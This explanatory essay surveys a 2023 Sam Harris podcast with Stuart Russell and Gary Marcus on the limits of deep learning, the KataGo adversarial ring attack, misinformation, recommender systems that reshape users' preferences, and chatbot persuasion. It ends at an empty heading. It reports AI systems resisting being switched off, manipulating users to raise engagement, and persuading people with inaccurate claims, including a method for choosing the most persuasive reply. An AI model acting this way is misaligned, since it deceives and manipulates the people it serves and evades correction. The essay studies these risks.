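# Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus with Sam Harris on "The Trouble with AI" (2023)

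## The conversation and its speakers

Sam Harris, an American neuroscientist and writer, published *The Trouble with AI* on 7 March 2023 as episode 312 of his podcast, *Making Sense*. His guests were Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur known for his criticism of mainstream AI research. They discussed the weaknesses of AI systems at the time, the harm those systems might do to public information, and the long-term risk of building machines more capable than people. The public version runs for just under 87 minutes, according to its 2023 entry in the podcast directory Podknife.

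OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes fluent answers to almost any request, on 30 November 2022, a little over three months before the episode. In February 2023 Microsoft added a similar chatbot to its search engine Bing, and early users soon published conversations in which it threatened them or said it loved them. OpenAI released GPT-4, a considerably stronger model, on 14 March, one week after the episode, so Russell and Marcus were judging ChatGPT as it was before GPT-4.

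Harris listed the topics in order on the episode's page. The conversation starts with the limits of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, then turns to the surprising power of narrow AI, ChatGPT, and a possible "misinformation apocalypse". Next come the difficulty of giving machines human values, the business model of the internet, the metaverse, and digital provenance, meaning a verifiable record of where a piece of media came from and any changes to it. The last part covers the use of AI to control other AI, the control problem itself, and emergent goals, which are aims nobody specified, such as staying switched on, that a system adopts because they serve its objective. It also covers locking down a machine's core values, programming it to be uncertain about human values, and the prospects of slowing or stopping AI progress. The order runs roughly from present harms to future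 ones, though human values come up well before the control problem.

### The terms

Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers by adjusting numerical weights to fit data. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the output to the next layer. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless. During training, a program compares each output with the desired one, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After many repetitions, the network does well on its training data and, if training succeeds, on new cases too. Engineers do not write the rules that the finished network follows, and working them out from the weights is very hard.

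A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that engineers train on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, training adjusts the model to lower the penalty −log *p*. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 1.39 for a probability of 0.25, about 0.69 for 0.5, and zero for 1. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. OpenAI trained ChatGPT further on example answers and human ratings so that it would respond to requests and not merely continue them. None of these steps guarantees that a fluent sentence is true, so LLMs are prone to hallucination, the usual name for a false statement that a model presents as fact.

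Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as playing chess or recognising faces. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do any intellectual task a person can, and superintelligence would far surpass people at all of them. A narrow system can be superhuman at its own task, as chess programs have been for decades. ChatGPT is hard to classify this way because its model was trained mainly on one narrow task, predicting text, yet it can write verse, computer code and business letters.

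The control problem is how people can keep power over machines more capable than themselves. Whether they can depends on the machine's objective, the quantity its makers build or train it to maximise. Much of Russell's work concerns what happens when that objective is slightly wrong.

### Russell and the danger of competence

Russell wrote the standard textbook in the field he criticises, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig. According to Harris's page, 1,500 universities in 135 countries use it. Russell also directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. CHAI's *Stuart Russell and Alison Gopnik Featured in Sam Harris' Podcast* (2019) records his earlier appearance on the podcast, that April, to discuss an anthology of essays on AI.

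In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argued that AI research had rested on a bad definition of intelligence from the beginning. Researchers called a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions could be expected to achieve its objectives, and left people to supply those objectives. In McKinsey's *Why we need to rethink the purpose of AI*, an interview with the economist and technologist James Manyika, Russell proposed abandoning the aim of creating "intelligent" machines.

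Russell starts from the fact that nobody can write down everything people care about. Any objective simple enough to program will leave something out, and nothing in that objective makes the machine protect what is missing. Russell had put this in mathematical form in a 2014 comment for the website Edge. Suppose a system optimises over *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them. The system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values if doing so helps at all, and people may value one of those variables greatly. In the familiar example, King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too.

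In Russell's account, a fixed objective becomes more dangerous as the machine pursuing it becomes more competent, even if the machine has no malice or consciousness. A weak machine with a faulty objective is a nuisance, since someone notices the fault and switches it off. A stronger machine finds more ways to sacrifice what its objective omits and is better able to prevent anyone from interfering. Russell therefore proposes machines that remain uncertain about what people want.

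### Marcus and the danger of incompetence

Marcus came to AI from child psychology. His early research at MIT examined children who say "goed" and "breaked". These errors suggest that they are applying a rule, since few adults say such words for a child to copy. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he argued that neural networks alone could not explain human thought and that a theory of the mind also needed symbols and rules for manipulating them. He later founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016.

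He applied the same argument to engineering in *Rebooting AI* (2019), which he wrote with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. They argued that deep learning alone would not produce machines that people could trust. A network that has learned statistical patterns may do well on cases like those in its training data but fail absurdly on an unusual one. A person facing the unusual case would rely on a general understanding of objects, people and causes.

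Marcus explained the distinction between bottom-up and top-down knowledge in Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021). Bottom-up knowledge comes from correlations in raw data, and GPT-3, an LLM that OpenAI had released the year before, was very good at acquiring it. Top-down knowledge concerns how the world works, including which things exist, what they can do and why. People combine the two whenever they perceive anything, and Marcus wanted AI systems to do the same. In practice he favoured combining neural networks with symbolic methods, in which programmers represent facts and rules explicitly. Introducing *Gary Marcus on Artificial Intelligence and Common Sense*, an episode of his own podcast, the physicist Sean Carroll described the more pessimistic part of Marcus's position, that the features that make neural networks powerful also keep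 them from developing common sense. If so, more of the same training cannot give it to them.

Marcus's fears followed from this diagnosis. Three weeks after the episode, he wrote in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that he worried about "MAI risk", the risk from mediocre AI, meaning unreliable systems that companies deploy widely and connect to the outside world. A program can do damage without being brilliant if enough people rely on it. He was not immediately worried about superintelligent machines escaping human control. That June he granted that people were building AI systems without very good control over them, but in remarks published in the Taipei Times (2023) he described the resulting risks as "maybe not literally existential".

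### Harris, the worried and the unworried

Harris had been warning about superintelligence since at least January 2015, when he answered Edge's question for that year with a short essay, "Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?" In his June 2016 TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, he described a scenario he considered "both terrifying and likely to occur", and complained that audiences found it entertaining. He asked listeners to grant only that intelligence is information processing in physical systems, that people will keep improving their machines, and that human beings are nowhere near the highest possible intelligence. Given those premises, he argued, people will eventually build something that outthinks them. Speed alone could be enough, because electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so a machine no cleverer than a team of good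 researchers would do some 20,000 years of their work in a week.

Harris feared that superintelligent machines might treat people the way people treat ants, which they don't hate but give little thought to when the ants are in the way (Davey, 2016, *Sam Harris TED Talk*). He did not expect armies of malicious robots. His argument does not depend on any particular method of building AI. If Marcus is right about deep learning, the day Harris fears may be further off, but this would not affect his three premises. The premises also leave open what objectives such a machine would have, a gap that Russell's work fills.

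Summify's *The Trouble with AI* is the fullest written account of how Harris opened the 2023 episode, but it is machine-made and not always reliable. It misspells Eliezer Yudkowsky's name as "eleazarudkowski", for example. According to this summary, Harris began with a "paradox of expertise" and the state of public trust. He was troubled that people without relevant qualifications could sway the public on matters such as vaccine safety or geopolitical emergencies. He then divided the people he had discussed AI with over the years into those who were worried about it and those who were not. The worried group included Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expects superintelligence to end in human extinction, and Harris generally counted himself in it too.

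Experts disagree on this subject, so deferring to them does not help a listener much. Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist who supervised Marcus's doctorate, is among the unworried. He argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that it is incoherent to imagine a machine smart enough to take over the world but foolish enough to wreck it through a basic misunderstanding of its instructions. Russell and Pinker debated the existential threat for about forty minutes on a podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology.

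Marcus does not fit neatly into either of Harris's camps. In March 2023 he was increasingly alarmed by AI, but his concern was with products already on the market. Grouping him with Russell because both were worried would obscure most of their disagreements.

### What they shared and what divides them

Both guests doubted that making LLMs larger would lead to AGI, though not with equal confidence. One listener, writing in *GPT 4 solves Gary Marcus induced flubs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, understood both men to believe that current techniques were insufficient, and recalled that they had cited recent attacks on KataGo, a superhuman Go program. Another listener, commenting under the post, objected to treating their views as the same. According to this listener, Russell had pushed back when Marcus called the point obvious, and had mentioned that some prompts moved him in the opposite direction.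 These are only two listeners' recollections, but they fit the men's other work. Marcus had staked much of his reputation on the limits of neural networks, whereas Russell's argument about objectives would hold whichever method led to AGI.

They were also alarmed at how carelessly companies were releasing their systems in 2023, and this objection did not depend on AGI being close. After signing an open letter that called for a pause in AI development, Russell said on a World Economic Forum podcast that a powerful technology had arrived without the regulation to go with it. Marcus had warned in Scientific American that systems like ChatGPT were unreliable and could create an "avalanche of misinformation".

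They differ on whether making AI reliable would also make it safe. Marcus thinks the two are closely connected. Soon after GPT-4 came out, he wrote on Twitter that he could not imagine how anyone would achieve "alignment" (getting a system to act on human values and intentions) with a system that could not understand the word "third". A commenter copied the post into the same LessWrong thread. He still held this view in December 2025, when Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) quoted him as saying of LLMs that "you can't really align them". If he is right, a system has to understand the world dependably before anyone can make it behave well, so work on reliability also contributes to safety.

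According to Summify, Marcus spoke up in the episode for AI that people could interpret more easily, and Russell replied that highly competent, reliable AI would still pose a control problem. If a medical chatbot invents the dose of a drug, the harm comes from a failure of competence, and better engineering reduces it. But if a system manages a city's water supply flawlessly to minimise cost, under an objective that omits the needs of some of the people who drink the water, better engineering makes it more effective at depriving them. The system might well know that people do not want this, as Pinker would presumably argue any machine with a real understanding of people would. But its objective can still differ from what it knows people want, and improving its understanding does not change the objective.

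## Why the guests doubted deep learning

On 17 February 2023, less than three weeks before the episode, Richard Waters of the Financial Times reported that the American amateur Kellin Pelrine had won 14 of 15 games against one of the world's best Go programs. According to *Man beats machine at Go in human victory over AI* (2023), Pelrine ranked one level below the top amateurs and played without direct help from a computer. Machines had seemed to surpass humans at Go in 2016, when AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. In *David beats Go-liath*, Marcus concluded that "superhuman" intelligence, even in limited domains, "isn't always what you think".

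According to Summify's summary of the Harris episode, Russell cited the newspaper's report as a recent event that had added to his concern about AI's limitations. He was one of the researchers who had found the weakness that Pelrine exploited.

### The ring that Go programs misjudge

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, starts with a small group of the attacker's stones, which KataGo surrounds with a closed ring of its own. The attacker then places stones around the outside of the ring, gradually filling the empty points next to it. KataGo could still save the ring but plays elsewhere, typically estimating its chance of winning at more than 99%. Often the estimate drops sharply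 only one move before the attacker fills the last empty point and captures the whole ring, which decides the game.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found this trap by training a second program to beat KataGo. The program trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, rather than against itself as Go programs usually do. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies, but had no access to the network's weights. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it improved. Its first successful trick was to make KataGo pass too early under computer scoring rules. The researchers blocked that with a hand-written rule and repeated the training, and the second attacker found the ring.

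KataGo combines its network with a search through possible future moves, so it becomes stronger when it examines more positions. At 4,096 positions per move it is already much stronger than the best human players, but the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. At ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. The attacker loses to human amateurs, so it had found a blind spot in KataGo without becoming good at Go. Training it took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

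Pelrine, a co-author of the paper, studied the attacker's games and learned to set the trap by hand. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would be almost certain to beat anyone. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each examined 100,000 positions per move.

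KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the trap was already under way. This nearly stopped the original attacker, but the attacker regained much of its success after further training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences: KataGo versions given much more of this practice, nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns improving, and a Go program built on a different type of network. Newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new variants of the ring.

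| Defending program | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, practice on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such practice | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024, more again | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
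| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |

The defences made attacks harder, but the defended programs learned to handle only particular rings. People find the variants about equally easy to deal with, and a player can explain the danger to a novice. Ordinary users had less reason to worry, because enthusiasts and professionals had played and analysed games with KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw before. The result matters most where someone has a motive to search for weaknesses, or where a system will eventually meet conditions missing from its training.

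### Circuits and general rules

Russell attributed failures of this kind to the design of deep neural networks. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023), which he gave to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, described them as essentially circuits with billions or trillions of adjustable parameters. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) had already listed "the expressive limitations of circuit-based representations" among the reasons he expected the field to change course. He thought that within a decade or so researchers would return to systems built from separate parts with clear meanings, based on logic and probability, and use deep learning mainly to connect them to raw sensory data.

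In a simple circuit, signals enter at one end, pass once through a fixed series of components and leave at the other. A computer program can contain a loop, which repeats a step as often as necessary. A program can check whether a Go group is in danger by starting from one stone, adding every neighbouring stone of the same colour, repeating until none are left, and counting the empty points around the result. Those few lines work for a group of any shape. A circuit needs components for every repetition it might need to perform, and training has to set all of them correctly. If large rings rarely appear in training, the components needed to recognise them may never be set correctly. According to Summify's summary, the episode draws the same contrast, using a programming language as the example of an expressive way to represent knowledge.

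The ring attack is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. Tseng and colleagues suspected self-play training instead, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions that would expose its mistake.

Arithmetic is a cleaner test, and the episode apparently used it too, with the example of a model that could not multiply four-digit numbers despite seeing many examples. There are 9,000 four-digit numbers, which makes 81 million possible problems. Memorising them all would take an enormous table, but the method children learn at school can be written in a few lines. For 1,234 × 5,678, the rightmost column is 4 × 8 = 32, which gives a 2 and carries 3. The next column is 4 × 7 + 3 × 8 = 52, plus the carried 3 makes 55, which gives a 5 and carries 5. The third is 4 × 6 + 3 × 7 + 2 × 8 = 61, plus the carried 5 makes 66, which gives a 6 and carries 6. Four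 more columns complete the answer, 7,006,652.

In general, number the digits of the two factors from the right, starting at zero, and call them *aᵢ* and *bⱼ*. The total for column *k* is

*tₖ* = *rₖ₋₁* + the sum of all *aᵢbⱼ* with *i* + *j* = *k*,

where *rₖ₋₁* is the carry from the column before, and zero for the first. The digit to write down is the remainder when *tₖ* is divided by 10, and the new carry is the whole number of tens in *tₖ*. The same rule multiplies numbers with four hundred digits. Someone who has grasped it has no need of 81 million examples, or even 81 thousand.

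### What training finds

Circuits can multiply, however, and every computer processor contains one that does. Multiplying two four-digit numbers by the school method takes only 16 products of single digits and some additions, so a small circuit can express the rule. Such a circuit only handles numbers up to a fixed length, since one built for four digits has no inputs for a fifth. But a network of modest size can represent four-digit multiplication, so if it gets the answer wrong, the fault must lie in what it learned in training.

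Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* using small transformers, the type of network behind LLMs. They trained a two-layer network on 80,800 examples, about a thousandth of the 81 million. When they gave it only problems and answers, it got about 1% of the products right, and a twelve-layer network did no better. Yet the two-layer network got around 81% of the individual digits right. It quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, then the third from the right, but never learned the four in between, which depend on many products and carries at once.

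The researchers then kept the small network but changed how they trained it. In one version, they showed it the intermediate steps at first, then removed a few more at each stage until only the problem and answer remained. It reached 100% on 1,000 new problems. In another, they left out the written steps but added a training signal that rewarded tracking the running total in each column, and the network reached 99%. The network could represent the rule all along, but ordinary training had got stuck on a partial solution. This counts against a strict reading of Russell's point about expressiveness, but it supports his broader complaint, which Marcus shared, that a network can be trained on a great many examples of a simple rule and still fail to learn it.

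LLMs also have a way around the fixed number of layers. When a model writes out its working, it reads each new token back in before producing the next, so every written step adds another pass through the network, much like a loop. *ChatGPT (4) can do 3-digit multiplication* (2023), an August post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, reported that GPT-4 could multiply three-digit numbers by breaking them into parts. With four-digit numbers, it still broke them up correctly but went wrong when it had to add 16 terms.

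A real loop can do far more. In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) arranged the products of digits on a grid, as in long multiplication on paper, and trained a network with only 321 parameters to carry out one small step at a time. Each cell's update depended only on its immediate neighbours. The program then repeated the step until nothing changed. After training on binary numbers of two to six digits, it was correct in every test, on numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits. Five other designs, including transformers, also learned the single step perfectly, but failed on longer numbers when they had to repeat it.

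Wei concluded that multiplication had seemed harder than it was because researchers had been asking networks to do it in an unsuitable form. That may be true, but Wei chose the suitable form and supplied the correct next step for every training example, so a person who already understood long multiplication did a good part of the work. The experiment shows that a network can learn a rule that extends far beyond its examples. It is harder to say whether a network will find a suitable form by itself for a problem that nobody has solved.

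### Marcus on generalisation and hallucination

Marcus had long had similar doubts because he thought networks fail on cases unlike their training data. More data lets them handle a wider range of cases, but new cases still fall outside it. In March 2022 he made this argument to a wide audience in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay in Nautilus. It opened with a 2016 prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that deep learning would surpass radiologists within five years. Hinton had advised people to "stop training radiologists now", but hospitals still needed them in 2021.

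Marcus's other main evidence was hallucination. In November 2022, Meta released Galactica, an LLM trained on scientific texts, and withdrew the public version after three days of criticism. Galactica had produced a report that Elon Musk was dead. Musk was alive, as was clear from plenty of ordinary text. But text about Musk often mentions Tesla, and text about Tesla sometimes mentions fatal crashes. A model that predicts likely words can combine these pieces into a fluent sentence that appears in no source, without having to look up whether the person is alive. Marcus wanted AI to keep explicit records of people, things and events, and to check what it wrote against them. This is the practical case for neurosymbolic AI, the hybrid of neural networks and symbols that he had long favoured.

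Russell saw hallucination as a sign of the same gap. He told the Senate that ChatGPT might not be "answering questions in the usual sense", since there was evidence that it did not consult a coherent internal model of the world. A colleague had seen it say that an elephant is bigger than a cat, and then that neither is bigger than the other. Russell called this evidence anecdotal, because nobody understood how ChatGPT worked inside.

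### The record since 2023

The doubts about capability have not held up well. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out what to do in unfamiliar environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored below 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The gap of nearly thirty points shows how much performance can still depend on the software around a model, but even the lower score was far beyond the leading models eight months earlier.

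Open problems in mathematics are a stricter test because their solutions can't be in the training data. In October 2026, an AI from OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how much time computers need to solve certain logic problems. Lance Fortnow described the result and its machine-checked proof in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, also with a machine-checked proof of the main result.

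Anyone who concluded in 2023 that deep learning systems could not reason their way to something new was wrong, and the wall in Marcus's title did not stop their progress. The multiplication example is also out of date, at least for models that write out their working or run code. Russell forecast a return to logic and probability by about 2032, but the field has not moved that way so far. Both men also made a narrower claim, that just enlarging the LLMs of the time would not be enough. Recent history does not test that claim cleanly, because developers both enlarged the models and trained them to reason step by step and use tools.

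Reliability has improved less. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen for difficulty. The older model, o4-mini, answered 75% wrongly and declined to answer 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 26% wrongly and declined 52%. It also got slightly fewer right, 22% against 24%, so its lower error rate came entirely from declining more often. OpenAI argued that models learn to bluff because most tests reward lucky guesses and give no credit for admitting ignorance. If so, developers can reduce hallucination by changing the incentives, and it is less inherent to the method than Marcus supposed. But a model that gets a quarter of such questions wrong still needs someone to check it. These 2025 results on hard questions are a poor guide to how often current models make mistakes in everyday use.

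### Marcus's reply

Marcus has not conceded, pointing out that the systems are still unreliable and that the strongest ones are no longer plain neural networks. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he argued that new models had improved partly because they could use symbolic tools, such as a program that runs Python code. He and the physicist Brian Greene returned to the theme in a World Science Festival talk, discussing what the field was doing "behind the scenes to compensate".

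There is good evidence that combining neural and symbolic methods helps. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a purely symbolic program that Case and Danger built in 2026 for ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the same series. It solved 13.33% of the public tasks for about $0.000035 each. When they joined it to the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, more than either scored alone. GPT-6.2 Astra has scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, though without the contest's tight limits on computing power. Symbolic methods may matter most where money or energy is short.

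Marcus's reply is weak because the network now does most of what he thought networks could not do. He recommended hybrids in which programmers would supply explicit facts and rules about the world, but in today's systems the network determines which program is needed, writes it, runs it and interprets the result. Anyone could combine Python with a neural network in 2019, but using it to attack an open problem required better networks than existed that year.

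His argument about trust is stronger. A machine-checked proof can be trusted because Lean, a symbolic program, has verified every step, however many mistakes the model made along the way. No comparable program can check a paragraph about a living person or a recommendation to a patient, so the reader must rely on the network alone. Adding a symbolic component does not by itself make a system reliable, however. KataGo was a hybrid from the start, with an explicit search that could examine ten million positions before each move, but the search relied on the network to evaluate those positions, and the network wrongly rated the ring of stones as safe.

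## How AI could damage public information

Marcus feared misinformation in large part because hallucination, a serious fault in a chatbot that people consult for facts, hardly matters to someone who wants to spread falsehoods. Russell shared this fear, but he also argued that recommender systems, the software that chooses what each user of a platform sees next, could damage public life even if every post they showed were true.

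### Falsehood at almost no cost

Marcus set out his argument a few months before the episode, in Scientific American's *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous*. Shawn Oakley, an independent researcher, had asked ChatGPT to write about vaccines in the style of disinformation. It cited an invented study in the Journal of the American Medical Association that supposedly found the COVID-19 vaccine effective in only about 2 out of 100 people. A human propagandist could have made up the same study, but would have needed time to write it up and more time for each new one.

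According to Marcus, Russian troll farms spent more than a million dollars a month during the 2016 US election. When he wrote, a custom-trained LLM cost less than $500,000 and could then produce articles for almost nothing. In *The long shadow of GPT*, Marcus predicted that states and extremist groups would use LLMs this way to try to sway elections.

Marcus pointed to the "firehose of falsehood", a Russian propaganda method that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described in 2016. The method relies on volume and uncertainty, so the stories can contradict one another and no one has to believe any particular one. Readers who see enough of them may stop trusting true reports as well.

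AI-generated text can damage public information through its volume, even when no one means harm. Soon after ChatGPT came out, users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, posted so many ChatGPT answers that the site temporarily banned such answers. They looked good but were too often wrong. Anyone could generate one in seconds, but a competent programmer needed much longer to check it.

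Stack Overflow already had readers looking for answers, but a propagandist has to find an audience, and LLMs do not make it easier to get people's attention. Marcus's argument is therefore more convincing about how much falsehood people would produce than about how much others would read or believe.

### Feeds that change their users

Russell's argument starts from the number a platform tries to maximise. In the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?*, he said that a recommender can maximise clicks by sending people a chain of content that turns them into "somebody else", who will click more readily on whatever comes next. He said this is more effective than finding out what users like and sending them more of it, which is how most people assume recommenders work.

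Suppose a platform shows a user 100 items, one at a time. If it leaves her tastes alone, she clicks on half of them, for 50 clicks. It could instead start with 10 items that she likes less but that gradually change her tastes. She clicks on only three of those, but then on 80% of the remaining 90, or 72, for a total of 75 clicks.

A short-sighted system picks whatever is most likely to get the next click. It leaves the user as she is because that gives a 0.5 chance of a click, compared with 0.3 if it tries to change her. A system that plans ahead to maximise total clicks will change her. It loses two clicks over the first 10 steps but gains 0.3 of a click at every later step, so it makes up the loss within seven more steps. This can happen without the engineers intending it or the system having political opinions.

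The example assumes that the platform can change the user and that she will click more afterwards. Russell gave a reason for the second assumption in his July testimony, published as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023). A recommender does better when it can predict what a user will choose, and he thought it common sense that people with more extreme views are more predictable. He therefore expected polarisation, though he acknowledged that his evidence came from theory and simulations.

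Russell had worked on one of those simulations. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a short-sighted recommender with one that planned ahead, using simulated users whose tastes shifted in response to what they saw. The planner scored 7.49 for engagement, against 5.71 for the short-sighted system, and pushed users strongly towards one part of the range of possible tastes. The researchers then scored the same recommendations by the tastes users had at the start. The short-sighted system's score fell to 1.99 and the planner's to −0.08, meaning that the planner gave users almost nothing they would originally have valued.

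The short-sighted system also changed its users, though much less. It does not change the user in the toy case, because the only way to do so begins with a loss. On a real platform, the item most likely to get a click now may also shift someone's tastes, so banning long-term planning would not remove the problem.

The simulation cannot show how often this happens on real platforms. Carroll and colleagues made some of their simulated users' possible tastes more predictable than others, a difference the planner could exploit. They also wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation real recommenders cause.

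Even with good data, it would be hard to decide which changes in users' preferences count as harm. Russell noted that reading the Financial Times changes a person's preferences too, and most people call that becoming informed. Users radicalized by a feed don't usually complain, because they now think they were deluded before. If a platform is supposed to serve their preferences, someone has to decide whether to serve the old ones or the new ones. Russell thought moral philosophy had no good answer.

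### Advertising and Netflix

Most large social media platforms charge advertisers, not users. Their revenue depends roughly on how many people use the service, how long they stay, how many advertisements they see per hour, and how much advertisers pay for each. A platform that keeps someone scrolling for another half hour earns more that day, whether that person is looking at a friend's wedding photographs or reading about a conspiracy theory.

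According to Summify's summary of the episode, Netflix came up as a contrast. It also tries to hold its viewers' attention, but its business does not depend on pushing misinformation. Subscribers pay the same however much they watch, so Netflix mainly needs them to think the subscription is worth keeping.

The contrast is useful but incomplete. Netflix introduced a cheaper subscription with advertisements in November 2022, four months before the episode. It also chooses and pays for everything in its catalogue, whereas anyone can post on a social network. A social network that charged its users would still have a vast number of strangers' posts to rank, and it might still rank them by engagement to keep people subscribing.

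### AI in the 2024 and 2026 elections

In April 2023, Marcus predicted that manipulation would make the 2024 US election a train wreck (Marketplace, *Without AI regulation, the “information apocalypse” looms, expert says*, 2023).

It did not turn out that way. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem* (2024), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI that the magazine Wired had collected from that year's elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, had used AI-generated presenters to protect themselves from the government. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that people could have made most of the deceptive items cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that fact-checkers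 rated on its platforms during major elections in 2024.

Both counts are incomplete, because Wired could list only the cases somebody had noticed, and a fact-checker usually cannot tell whether a person or an LLM wrote a false paragraph. Still, an effect large enough to wreck the election should have left clearer evidence.

AI became far more common in American campaigns over the next two years. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads...* (2026) reports that this spending for the November midterms was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. Republican-affiliated groups placed about 90% of the ads. Some used AI in place of stock footage, but others were deepfakes, including a fabricated monologue by a candidate for the Senate in Texas. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 campaign videos made at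 least partly with AI. More than 70% did not disclose the use of AI, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...* (2026).

Spending doesn't measure how many votes the campaigns moved, but the campaigns did operate openly under their own names. Marcus had worried mostly about foreign governments and anonymous troll farms, but in 2026 established American political groups were using the same technology, usually without telling viewers that they were using it.

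### How far a chatbot can move people

An LLM can also argue with one person at a time, unlike advertisements and fake articles, which are the same for everyone who sees them, and it seems to have the most influence when it does this. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 LLMs try to persuade British adults on 707 political issues, in three experiments with 76,977 participants. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of people whom no chatbot had tried to persuade.

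The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by almost 12 points. A conversation with an earlier version was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it wrote, and between 36% and 42% of the earlier version's effect remained a month later.

Russell had warned the Senate about disinformation that LLMs tailor to each individual. In these experiments, tailoring added less than half a point to the persuasive effect on average. Telling the model to use facts and evidence helped much more, raising the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. The most persuasive models made a great many factual claims.

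Many of those claims were wrong. When the researchers told the March version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. However, the errors do not seem to have caused the persuasion, because one large model became less accurate but no more persuasive when the researchers told it to invent facts. This complicates Marcus's argument, because a propagandist may gain more from making many mostly true claims than from lying, and fact-checkers would have much less to object to.

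Hackenburg and colleagues also built a system similar to Russell's recommender, but designed it to change people's minds. They trained a second model to predict which reply would shift a person's opinion most. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked one. With this addition, a small model that anyone can download shifted opinions by about 9 points instead of about 6, making it as persuasive as the much larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Safeguards at the leading companies will not stop someone who can do this on their own computer.

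People are no longer clearly better than AI at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI beat several groups of people in a persuasion contest, including elite debaters who counted four world champions and eleven continental champions among them. The paper also cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations with the public.

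The main obstacle is getting people to talk to a chatbot about politics. The British participants had signed up for a paid survey, and the researchers doubted that many people would choose to have a dense political argument with one. But hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A company or government that quietly adjusted one of those chatbots would already have an audience.

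### Experiments on real feeds

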